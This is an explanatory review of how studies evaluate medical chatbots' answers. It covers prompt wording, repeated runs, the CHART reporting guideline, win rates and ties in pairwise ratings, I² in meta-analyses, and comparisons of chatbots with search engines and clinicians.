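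Some researchers add instructions to improve the answers, such as telling the model to act as a specialist. Holmes and colleagues tried five introductions to their exam questions and got consistent results, but GPT-4 did 5% better when they asked it to explain before answering. Nguyen and colleagues told two models that they were board-certified radiologists following a named guideline. This improved the answers to open-ended questions but not to questions with a list of options. Both results come from 2023 and may not hold for newer models. Few patients would type such instructions, so a score obtained with them applies best to a tool that has them built in.

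Researchers can also fit the instructions too closely to their own questions. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* (2026), an expert panel studied the errors in a first round of answers, then wrote an improved prompt. The researchers compared one model's answers before and after the change, in what they call an exploratory within-sample comparison. A prompt written to fix known errors should do well on the questions that produced them, so researchers need new questions to measure how much it helps in general.

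The language of the prompt matters because models are usually trained on far more English than other languages. Li and colleagues asked their questions in Chinese. Jiang and colleagues, who also worked in China, translated Chinese candidate questions into English before testing, so their scores may not hold for patients who type in Chinese.

### Four wordings of one cancer question

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, an early study, Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) tested whether small changes in wording affect a model's advice. They asked GPT-3.5 for treatment advice on 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer, wording each question in four ways for a total of 104 prompts. The model's training data ended in 2021, so oncologists checked the answers against that year's guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a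 US group of cancer centres.

| Wording (X is the diagnosis) | All treatments named followed the guidelines | At least one treatment was not part of any recommended treatment | No treatment named |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is a recommended treatment for X according to NCCN? | 19 of 26 | 1 of 26 | 2 of 26 |
| What is a recommended treatment for X? | 15 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| How do you treat X? | 15 of 26 | 3 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
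| What is the treatment for X? | 17 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

The wording that named the guidelines did best on the first two measures, but few patients would know to mention them. All four wordings got the same scores on all five of the oncologists' criteria for only 9 of the 26 diagnoses.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the recommendations varied with the wording. But they scored only one answer per prompt, and the answers might have varied almost as much if they had sent the model the same wording four times. The scoring also added variation, since all three oncologists agreed on only 62% of the scores. Even the widest gap in the table's third column, between 1 and 6 answers out of 26, is not statistically significant in an exact paired test, no matter which diagnoses the errors fell on. To measure the effect of wording, the researchers would have needed to send each version several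 times.

### One run or several

Comparisons between models have the same problem when researchers ask each question once. If one chatbot answers a question correctly and another doesn't, the second may lack the knowledge, or it may usually get the question right and have made a chance error this time. Such chance errors largely even out over hundreds of questions, but in a small set they can decide the ranking. In the Ewing sarcoma study, for example, ChatGPT's lead over Claude came from two answers.

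A single run also can't show whether a model's errors are constant or occasional. A model that always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails the rest would score about 80%, and so would a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Asking the questions again could reveal the second model's errors, but the first model would repeat the same ones.

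Estimates of how consistent chatbots are differ widely. Lee and colleagues cite early studies that found reproducibility of 90% to 100%. Li and colleagues cite a study of 100 questions about diseases of the eye's surface in which GPT-4, the best of five models, stayed correct across repeated tests on only 59%. These figures may measure different things, because a researcher can count an answer as reproduced if it makes similar points, gets the same score or is correct every time. The number of runs also matters. If a model has an independent 95% chance of being right in each run, it will answer about 90% of the questions correctly in both of two runs but only 77% in all of five. Runs on the same day mainly show chance variation, while runs weeks apart may also reflect changes to the product.

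Repeats are not extra questions. If researchers ask 50 questions five times each, they get 250 answers, but they still have only 50 questions. Statisticians can estimate how many independent answers the repeats are worth:

effective number of answers = (n × m) / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number of runs, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between runs of the same question. If ρ is 1, a question gets the same result every time and the repeats add no precision. If ρ is 0, two runs of the same question are no more alike than runs of different questions. With 50 questions, five runs and a ρ of 0.8, the 250 answers give about as much precision as 60 independent answers. For a model that scores 80%, the 95% margin of error is then about 10 percentage points either way. Treating all 250 answers as separate questions would wrongly halve that margin to about 5 points.

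The simplest correct analysis is to average the runs for each question and then compare the models question by question. Researchers can also calculate confidence intervals by resampling, as long as they keep all the runs of a question together. They should also report how often the result changed between runs, because an average hides this. Choosing the best run for each question would make a model look better than it is.

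### What the papers report

In the 137 early studies that Huo and colleagues reviewed, most researchers left out most of these details.

| Detail | Studies that reported it (of 137) |
|---|---|
| Full description of the model version | 1 |
| Temperature | 2 |
| Repeated queries to check consistency | 3 |
| Place of the query | 5 |
| Language | 10 |
| Standardised prompts | 20 |
| Number of prompts or chat windows | 32 |
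| Who entered the questions | 36 |
| Date of the query | 54 |

Of the studies that used ChatGPT, 59 specified whether the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but developers released several versions under each name.

In Carl and colleagues' review of cancer studies, researchers opened a new chat for each prompt in 9 of 34 studies and repeated their questions in 12. Lee and colleagues found no repeats in 63 of 89 studies scored by medical professionals or in 47 of 62 exam-based studies. Repeats look much rarer in Huo and colleagues' review, partly because they counted only repeats made to check consistency before publication. Some researchers may also have taken precautions that they didn't report.

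### The CHART guideline

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a list of what papers on such studies should report. Its developers first drew 120 candidate items from the review of 137 studies, then invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients, to rate them. Of these, 531 took part in both rounds of voting. A panel of 48, including four patient partners, then settled the list over three meetings, and researchers who had published earlier chatbot studies tried it out on published papers. Six journals published the guideline simultaneously, according to the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting of health research.

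CHART has 12 items, divided into 39 subitems. Authors who follow it give:

- the name and version of each model, and its release date or last update
- the source of the prompts, how the researchers developed them, and their full text
- the route of access, the exact date and place, and whether each prompt had its own chat
- all the answers
- the reference standard, the number and background of the raters, and whether the raters were blinded
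- how the researchers chose the sample size and analysed the data, including any test of reproducibility

The guideline covers studies that query a chatbot and evaluate its answers. It doesn't cover randomised trials or studies that follow patients over time.

A complete report can still describe a weak study. The word "any" in the last point means that authors can comply by stating that they didn't test reproducibility. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) illustrates the items with an invented study of appendicitis advice that does this. The study's raters also know which chatbot they are scoring. In one entry, surgeons thought a wrong answer could have caused considerable harm, but in the next, the researchers detected no potentially harmful answers. The Collaborative warns that its examples show how to fill in the checklist and aren't meant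 as models of good study design.

To judge a study's design, reviewers need a risk-of-bias tool, a set of questions about whether its methods are likely to have distorted its result. Huo, Collins and colleagues state that no appraisal tool exists for chatbot advice studies, so they didn't rate the quality of the 137 studies they reviewed. Without an agreed tool, reviewers have no standard way to give careful studies more weight. For clinical AI research in general, Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 46 tools, of which 26 were reporting guides and only two assessed risk of bias.

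### Studies that use CHART

*A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (Miao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports its methods in more detail than most of the early studies did. The researchers put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, a common imbalance of vaginal bacteria, to five chatbots between 10 and 14 July 2026. They opened a new chat for every question and switched off memory and personalisation where they could. The paper gives the dates, the city and the products' displayed names, and its supplement contains the answers and a completed CHART checklist.

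Miao and colleagues asked each question only once, in the same order, and tested the chatbots on different dates. They acknowledge that they can't separate differences between chatbots from the effects of the date, and that their results don't establish a stable ranking. The raters found 4 unsafe or potentially unsafe answers from ChatGPT and 9 from Doubao, with the other three chatbots in between. The differences were not statistically significant, and a second run might have changed the ranking. Sending each question to all five chatbots within a few minutes, in random order, would have removed the problem with dates with almost no extra work.

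Miao and colleagues also list what they failed to record, including whether they used free or paid accounts, whether they were logged in, and whether a product showed a notice that it had switched models. Some products switch to a weaker model when a user reaches a usage limit, so the answers in a long test session may come from two models under one name. CHART has no specific item for account type or usage limits.

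The two other studies have similar gaps. Jiang and colleagues followed CHART and used a new chat for each of their 53 questions, but they asked each question once and kept no record of account types or exact times. Li and colleagues, who drew on CHART's recommendations, documented their models and settings much more fully, but they also asked each question only once. Repeating the questions through an API would have taken little extra effort, but most of the added work would have been in scoring, with another 150 answers for their three raters to read.

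### Models that are out of date by publication

Scoring, writing and peer review take months, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. Li and colleagues published ten weeks after questioning the models, which is quick. Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in April 2026 and published in late August, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers can make a study useful for longer by publishing the questions, prompts and reference standard, so that others can repeat it with newer models.

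Some of the models Jiang and colleagues tested in April 2026 seem to have been old by then. They report using Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3-0324, but Ünyılmaz had tested the newer Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 a few months earlier. Either the public websites still offered the older versions, or Jiang and colleagues reported the wrong ones. They kept no screenshots, so readers can't check which models produced the answers.

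## Studies without a clinician comparison

In studies without clinicians' answers, researchers may score one model alone, compare several models, or compare a model with search results or a website, and each design supports a different conclusion.

### One model on its own

*Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of AI-Generated Medical Responses* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 180 questions from 33 physicians in 17 specialties. The median accuracy score was 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, where 5 meant nearly all correct. However, 36 answers (20%) scored 2 or lower, and 15 of those were completely incorrect. The study doesn't show whether a median of 5 is good enough for any particular use.

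A percentage score is also hard to interpret without knowing how clinicians would do on the same questions. A chatbot that answers 85% correctly has done well if the questions are hard enough that clinicians would get 70%, but if they would get 98%, it makes more than seven times as many errors as they do. In *Assessment Study of ChatGPT-3.5's Performance on the Final Polish Medical Examination* (2024), for example, the model scored between 57.5% and 63.5% on five editions of the exam, while the candidates averaged 81% to 83%.

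A score can still be meaningful without a clinician baseline if someone has established what level is safe. That level depends on the topic, since getting 15% of answers wrong would be far worse for drug doses than for the history of a disease.

A very high score on one measure can mean little. Carl and colleagues include a 2023 study by Gebrael and colleagues in which GPT-4 decided whether to admit 56 emergency patients with advanced prostate cancer. It identified 95.7% of those who needed admission, but only 18.2% of those who could go home. Admitting every patient would have scored 100% on the first measure without any medical knowledge.

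### Several models on the same questions

When several models answer the same questions and the same raters score them, no model has the advantage of easier questions or more lenient raters. The results can help someone who has already decided to use a chatbot choose one. They can't show that the best model is good enough, because a model can rank first even if all the models tested are poor.

The ranking also covers only the models the researchers tested. Yang and colleagues reviewed 71 studies, of which 70 included ChatGPT, 25 included Gemini or its predecessor Bard, and 9 included Claude. Most of these studies therefore can't show how ChatGPT compares with its main competitors.

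A small lead of one model over another is often due to chance. Suppose model A answers 42 of 50 questions correctly and model B answers 38. Suppose also that they were both right or both wrong on 44 questions, and that A got five of the other six right and B got one. An exact test gives p = 0.22, so chance could easily explain the lead. Comparing every pair among five models takes ten such tests, which raises the risk that at least one difference will look significant by chance.

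### A chatbot against search results or a website

Two studies in Carl and colleagues' review compared chatbots with search engines, which patients might use instead. In 2023, Rahsepar and colleagues put 40 questions about lung cancer to the chatbots GPT-3.5 and Bard and the search engines Bing and Google. GPT-3.5 received the top accuracy score for 70.8% of its answers, Bing for 61.7%, Google for 55.0% and Bard for 51.7%. In 2024, Wei, Fritz and Rajasekaran compared GPT-4 with Google on 49 questions about head and neck cancer. Google's sources scored 4.2 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for GPT-4.

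Researchers who compare a language model with a search engine have to decide what counts as the search engine's answer. A search returns a list of pages, and the page a reader chooses may be better or worse than the first result, depending on how careful or frightened the reader is. The outcome of the comparison therefore depends on how the researchers choose a page as well as on the search engine.

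Comparing a model with a single website can favour the website when the questions come from that site. Johnson and colleagues (2023), also in the review, took 13 questions about cancer myths from the US National Cancer Institute's website and compared ChatGPT's answers with the institute's. Raters judged 96.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 100% of the institute's accurate. The website already had an answer to every question tested, but it might not have had one for a patient who asked something else.

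Search engines now also show answers written by language models, such as Google's AI Overviews. A 2026 study by Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*, used one of these features as a comparator, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. Such a comparison is between two language models, one of which is part of a search engine.

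### Reasons to leave clinicians out

The most obvious reason to leave out a clinician comparison is that clinicians' answers take time and money to collect and score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Some purposes also don't require a comparison. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, that is a failure whatever a doctor would have written, and one such answer is enough to show that it can happen.

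If researchers check n independent answers and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% would therefore take about 300 answers without a failure. Ramadanov, Penchev and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT provides accurate and safe responses to patient questions on hip arthroscopy*, reviewed eight studies of questions about keyhole surgery on the hip. Their table lists 69 answers scored for safety, all of which passed, but by this rule up to about 4% of such answers could still be unsafe. The studies also included no high-risk or ambiguous cases, where dangerous answers are most likely.

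An absolute standard may also matter more than whether a chatbot matches clinicians. If doctors miss a certain drug interaction in 10% of cases, a chatbot that does the same is no worse than they are, but it may repeat the error for millions of people. But a chatbot that falls short of a specialist may still help someone who can't reach one.

Such a standard is useful only if researchers set it before they see the results, because otherwise they can call almost any score satisfactory. In Carl and colleagues' summary of earlier findings, ChatGPT's answers on cervical cancer were "satisfactory" with 53.1% receiving the top score on a four-point scale, while Bing's answers on lung cancer were "suboptimal" with 61.7%.

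### Choosing the better of two answers

Raters can also compare two models' answers to the same question and choose the better one. With this pairwise method, they don't have to decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which raters preferred its answer.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare four systems: three general-purpose models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8) and OpenEvidence, an AI tool built to answer clinicians' questions. The question set, Real-POCQi, contains 620 questions that US physicians typed into OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. A language model lightly reworded them to protect privacy.

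In 1,156 comparisons, 149 practising US physicians judged pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. The two answers appeared in random order and identical formatting, without the systems' names. The physicians judged which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. On each dimension, they could rate either answer "much better" or "somewhat better", or rate the two "about equal".

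#### How ties affect the win rate

A rating of "about equal" counts as a tie, and ties were common. On accuracy, physicians preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of comparisons and Claude to Gemini in 26.4%, so about 45% were ties. A system can therefore have a win rate below 50% and still win more often than it loses.

The treatment of ties can change the headline figure considerably. Against GPT-5.5, OpenEvidence won 45.0% of the accuracy comparisons and lost 14.7%, which leaves 40.3% as ties. The same judgements can produce three different win rates:

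| Treatment of ties | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wins for neither | 45% | 15% |
| Give half to each | 65% | 35% |
| Leave them out | 75% | 25% |

Feng and colleagues count ties as wins for neither. Their main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / all comparisons, including ties

It ranges from −100% to 100%, and for this pair it is about 30%. To give each system one figure per dimension, they average its win differences against the other three. These are the results of their main analysis, in which physicians saw the answers without citations:

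| Dimension | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

OpenEvidence came first on every dimension and GPT-5.5 came last. Each win for one system counts as a loss for another, so each row adds up to zero, apart from rounding. The table therefore can't show whether all four systems are excellent or all four are unsafe.

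Many of the preferences were also slight. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6 points.

Answer length probably affected the judgements too. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23.2 when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. Raters may be biased towards long answers, but a longer answer may also be better because it includes something important. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead, since OpenEvidence was ahead on accuracy even when its answer was shorter.

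The accuracy results are physicians' quick impressions. The physicians had no reference standard to check the answers against, and they took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and make five judgements. Physicians who judged the same pair agreed only weakly.

#### The source of the questions

Feng and colleagues work at universities and hospitals, including the University of California, San Francisco, and Harvard Medical School. They declare no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. To limit bias, the researchers fixed the analysis in advance, and Feng carried it out without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers, ratings and code.

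These precautions don't remove the advantage OpenEvidence may have had from the questions. Physicians may turn to it for the kinds of question it handles well, and the company has tuned it for its users. About half of the raters had an OpenEvidence account, and these raters may have recognised or preferred its style. Its win difference on accuracy was 33.8 among account holders and 22.6 among the others. The raters were also highly self-selected, as only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians who were emailed completed the survey.

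The physicians also compared answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, which has no connection with OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence still came first on all five dimensions, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on questions from its own users. Its win difference on accuracy was smaller, though, at 14.1.

Vishwanath and colleagues reached the opposite result in the same month. They found that general-purpose models (the same version of Gemini and slightly older versions of GPT and Claude) did better than two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. One part of their study used 100 questions that physicians had asked a general-purpose model while working. Both studies therefore used questions from users of the kind of system that did better.

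The two studies also disagree on HealthBench, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the difference. The scoring may explain more of it. According to the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), Vishwanath and colleagues had a panel of three AI models score the HealthBench answers, whereas Feng and colleagues used physicians. For the 100 physicians' questions, three of twelve clinicians scored each answer on its own instead of choosing between two answers. Researchers could test these explanations by having the same raters judge answers to both question sets, individually and in pairs.

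### Averages across many studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Medical Responses*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2023) found 60 studies published in the first five months of 2023. They could pool only 17, all with multiple-choice questions, because the studies of open-ended questions used too many different scales. The average accuracy across the 17 studies was 56% (95% confidence interval 51% to 60%).

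That interval shows the uncertainty of the average, not the range in which the next study's result is likely to fall. The studies differed a good deal. For instance, ChatGPT averaged 63% on internal medicine and 49% on surgery, and Wei and colleagues report an I² of 87%.

#### What I² measures

I² (I-squared) is the approximate share of the variation between studies' results that reflects real differences between the studies and not chance. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* gives the usual formula, which for k studies is:

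I² = 100% × (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Researchers calculate Q by squaring each result's distance from the weighted average, dividing it by the variance expected from chance, and adding up the values. For a proportion p of n questions, that variance is p(1 − p)/n. If the studies' results differ only by chance, Q will be around the number of studies minus one, and I² will be near zero. Negative I² values count as 0%.

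I² doesn't measure how far apart the results are. Higgins and López-López (2025), in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis*, call this a common misreading. Higgins helped to introduce the measure in 2002. I² rises as studies get larger, even if the gap between their results stays the same. Suppose a model scores 80% in one study and 90% in another:

| Questions in each study | Q | I² |
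|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 50 | 2 | 50% |
| 500 | 20 | 95% |

If two studies' scores differ by 10 points, chance could easily produce that gap with 20 questions per study, but with 500 the gap almost certainly reflects a real difference. An I² of 87% means that chance explains little of the variation between the studies that Wei and colleagues pooled, not that the scores differed by 87%.

#### An I² of zero that can't be right

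Carl and colleagues averaged the results of early cancer studies that tested a single model. Mean accuracy was 63.6% for GPT-3.5 and 78.0% for GPT-4. They report an I² of 0% as "indicating a substantial variability" and later list "high heterogeneity resulting in low observed I²" as a limitation. Both descriptions are backwards, because an I² of 0% means that the results varied no more than chance would predict.

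The GPT-3.5 scores had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which is more than chance alone would explain. At an average accuracy of 63.6%, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points if every study had 50 questions, and about 15 if every study had only 10.

I² could not be 0% if the pool included both of the following GPT-3.5 studies. Lombardo and colleagues found 26% of 195 answers completely correct, while Marchi and colleagues found 92% of 68 answers accurate. These two results alone give a Q of about 210 and an I² above 99%. Adding studies can't reduce Q, so even with all 27 studies that Carl and colleagues considered eligible, I² would be at least 88%. If Lombardo's "correct but inadequate" answers also count as correct, the minimum is still about 60%.

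Carl and colleagues are therefore right that the results vary greatly, but their I² of 0% is almost certainly a mistake. They may have entered variances that were much too large, such as those for a single answer instead of a whole study. Readers who know what 0% means would conclude that the studies agree and that 63.6% is a dependable estimate. A later meta-analysis of cancer studies, *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* (2025), pooled 19 studies and found an average accuracy of 76.2% and a Q of 53.8, which gives a more plausible I² of about 67%.

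The averages are also a poor way to compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4's average was 14 points higher in single-model studies, but only 6 points higher (79% versus 73%) in studies that compared several models. Differences in the questions and scoring may account for part of the larger gap. The multi-model comparison is imperfect too, because not all of those studies tested both models.

#### What an average leaves out

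More recent reviews have the same difficulty. Ramadanov and colleagues pooled results for versions of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and found an average accuracy of 88.6%, with an I² of 85%. To combine different scales, they classified every score as acceptable or not. Two of the pooled studies tested GPT-4o and used a five-point scale with the same cut-off. In one, all 20 answers were acceptable, but in the other only 19 of 30 were. The model and scale were the same, so the gap must come from the questions, the raters or chance.

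When Ramadanov and colleagues left out the study with the lower scores, I² fell to 0% in some of their analyses. This identifies the study that disagreed with the rest but doesn't establish which scores were right, because that study's raters may have been too strict or the other studies' raters too lenient.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions*, avoided some of these problems with a network meta-analysis. They excluded studies that tested only one model and used the comparisons within each remaining study. If one study compares models A and B and another compares B and C, the method can estimate how A compares with C. This works only if the studies are similar enough for B to link them.

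The analysis covered 168 studies published up to October 2024. For each type of question, it gave every model a ranking score from 0 (certain to be worst) to 1 (certain to be best). ChatGPT-4o ranked first on exam-style questions, with a score of 0.92. These scores don't measure how many questions a model answers correctly, so a model that is right 60% of the time could score 0.92 if the others do worse.

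Some of the rankings are hard to believe. GPT-3, from 2020, scored 0.77 on exam-style questions, while the much newer Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.24. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models may have ranked lower because fewer studies had tested them. They also treated all human participants as a single competitor called "people", which ranked below several models on exam questions but first at naming the most likely diagnosis. For exam questions, direct and indirect comparisons differed significantly for three pairs, two of which included "people". This may be because the people in different studies had different levels of skill.

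## Comparing chatbot answers with clinicians' answers

Researchers compared models with clinicians in 63 of the 187 studies in Zhang and colleagues' ophthalmology review. The clinicians ranged from trainees to experienced specialists. Some wrote their answers for the study, while others had published theirs online beforehand. The same chatbot can look excellent or mediocre depending on how carefully the clinicians wrote their answers.

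### How researchers set up the comparison

The result depends first on which clinicians are included. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models available in early 2025 with general practitioners (GPs) who had under 5 years, 5 to 10 years or over 10 years of experience. On written cases that asked for a diagnosis and treatment, the best model did about as well as the least experienced GPs, and the other nine did worse. The study could therefore have reported that one model had caught up with doctors if it had included only junior GPs, or that every model fell short if it had included only senior ones.

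Researchers can use existing answers or ask clinicians to write new ones. Existing answers, such as replies on a forum or from a hospital's advice service, cost little and show what clinicians wrote in practice. But the clinicians wrote them for a particular person, perhaps in a hurry, and not for a panel of raters. New answers let researchers control the time, reference materials and instructions, but the clinicians know they are in a study and that no patient depends on what they write.

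The chatbot and the clinicians should also have the same information. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) compares an AI system with physicians whose reasoning about difficult cases was published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. To avoid giving the physicians an unfair advantage, the researchers left out cases in which the physician already knew the diagnosis, had helped to treat the patient or had used details missing from the case description.

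Before answers are scored, researchers try to remove clues to who wrote each one. They delete phrases such as "I am an online chatbot", label the answers neutrally and shuffle their order. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, which used 100 questions from a German advice website, also told the chatbot to write as if it were a physician, which may disguise the source but can also change the advice. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the physicians and the models filled in the same template, with headings in a fixed order. A template hides differences in layout but also prevents clinicians from answering in their usual way.

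Clinicians who write answers for the comparison should not also rate them. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, a study of Google's medical model Med-PaLM, one panel of clinicians wrote answers and a different panel rated them along with the model's.

The result of a comparison also depends on whether raters score the clinicians' answers or treat them as the reference standard. If a clinician's answer is the standard, the chatbot can at best equal it, and anything useful the chatbot adds may count as an error. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026), on advice for patients who have left hospital, labels the physicians' answers the "gold standard". But other physicians, who scored all the answers without knowing their source, rated the physicians' answers below those of every AI system on both accuracy and completeness.

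### Replies from a public forum

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used a design that several later teams have copied. The researchers randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer medical questions. Moderators check the credentials of volunteers who say they are health professionals, and each exchange in the sample included a reply from a verified physician. In December 2022, the researchers entered each question into a new session of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

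Three health professionals from a team of five judged each pair of answers without being told which came from the chatbot. They chose the better answer and rated each answer's quality and empathy from 1 to 5.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred, out of 585 judgements | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Mean quality | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Rated good or very good | 78.5% | 22.1% |
| Mean empathy | 3.65 | 2.15 |
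| Rated empathetic or very empathetic | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |

Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers far too often for it to be chance. The 95% confidence interval, 75.0% to 81.8%, is about what 585 independent judgements would give, but the judgements may not be independent, because three people judged each pair of answers. Treating each of the 195 questions as a single judgement would widen the interval to roughly 73% to 84%, still well above half.

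The raters did not score accuracy separately and could consider it only when rating quality and choosing the answer they preferred, so the 78.6% does not show how often ChatGPT gave better medical information. Their preferences also did not always match their quality ratings. For example, one person asked whether to see a doctor after running into a metal bar. The physician briefly listed danger signs and advised going to the emergency room if any of them appeared. The raters gave this reply a higher mean quality score than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33).

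Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that they had not validated their scales, that the raters were also coauthors, and that raters may have mistaken length for empathy. They also point out that forum questions differ from the messages patients send to their own doctors, which are often about test results, refills or an existing treatment plan.

### Answers written for the study

Google's researchers asked physicians to write new answers, as OpenAI later did for its benchmark HealthBench. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested Med-PaLM 2, the successor to Med-PaLM, on 1,066 medical questions of the kind the public asks. The physicians had no time limit and could look things up. The researchers told them to write for a layperson of average reading ability.

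Raters came from a pool of 15 physicians in the US, the UK and India. They saw two answers in random order, without being told the source, and chose the better one or declared a tie on each of nine qualities. Raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers on eight of them. For example, they judged that its answer better reflected medical consensus in 72.9% of comparisons. On the ninth, they judged that the physicians' answers contained less inaccurate or irrelevant material.

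In a smaller test with 140 questions, raters scored each answer on its own, and the model and the physicians scored about the same. Singhal and colleagues say this test was too small to detect differences of the size they saw. For the larger test, they increased the number of questions more than sevenfold and had raters compare answers in pairs, so readers can't tell how much each change contributed to the clearer result.

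They state several other limits:

- The physicians had no particular patient or clinical situation in mind.
- Each question had only one physician's answer, which can't show how much good physicians' answers vary.
- The physicians saw no examples of answers that raters would consider good or poor.
- The model's answers were often longer. In the smaller test, the median was 794 characters for Med-PaLM 2 and 338 for the physicians.
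- The researchers did not measure how far raters agreed in their preferences.

The lack of examples put the physicians at a disadvantage, because Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 partly on 64 examples from the same three collections that supplied the test questions. Three of the 15 raters had also written physician answers for the earlier Med-PaLM study. None of the three rated their own answers, and at least eight weeks passed between writing and rating.

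### Local clinicians and local cases

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models trained mostly on text from richer countries could advise nurses in Kenya. Kenyan nurses wrote 7,606 vignettes based on their work. The researchers removed unsuitable vignettes and poor clinician answers, leaving 5,107 vignettes. They sorted these into 12 areas of nursing, such as child health and emergency care, and randomly selected up to 46 from each, for a total of 507.

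The clinicians were 51 medical graduates, of whom 27 had less than a year of professional experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because junior doctors often supervise nurses in Kenyan public clinics. The graduates wrote their answers by hand at a workshop, as if advising a nurse, and did not see the scoring criteria. They typically took 10 to 15 minutes per vignette. Five models answered the same vignettes: GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma. The prompt described each model as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and instructed it to use local guidelines where appropriate.

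Six experienced family physicians, working in pairs, scored the answers from 1 to 5 in 11 areas without knowing who had written them. Higher scores are better in every area, including harm and omissions.

| Area | Clinicians' mean | Range of the five models' means |
|---|---|---|
| No critical information left out | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
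| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding of the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| No unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| Suitability for local conditions | 4.33 | Up to 4.86 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The models scored clearly higher in nine areas. The researchers excluded 231 low-quality or incomplete clinician answers before drawing the sample and another 15 that did not fit the nurse's question, but they describe no similar check on the models' answers. These exclusions probably raised the clinicians' scores, so they can't explain the models' higher scores.

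Length and instructions could explain part of the gap. The clinicians' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. A doctor advising a trained nurse can reasonably leave out the basics, but a rater looking for omissions may deduct points for leaving them out. The clinicians did best in areas where a short answer loses nothing, such as avoiding unnecessary information. Brevity is a less convincing explanation for their low scores on understanding the question.

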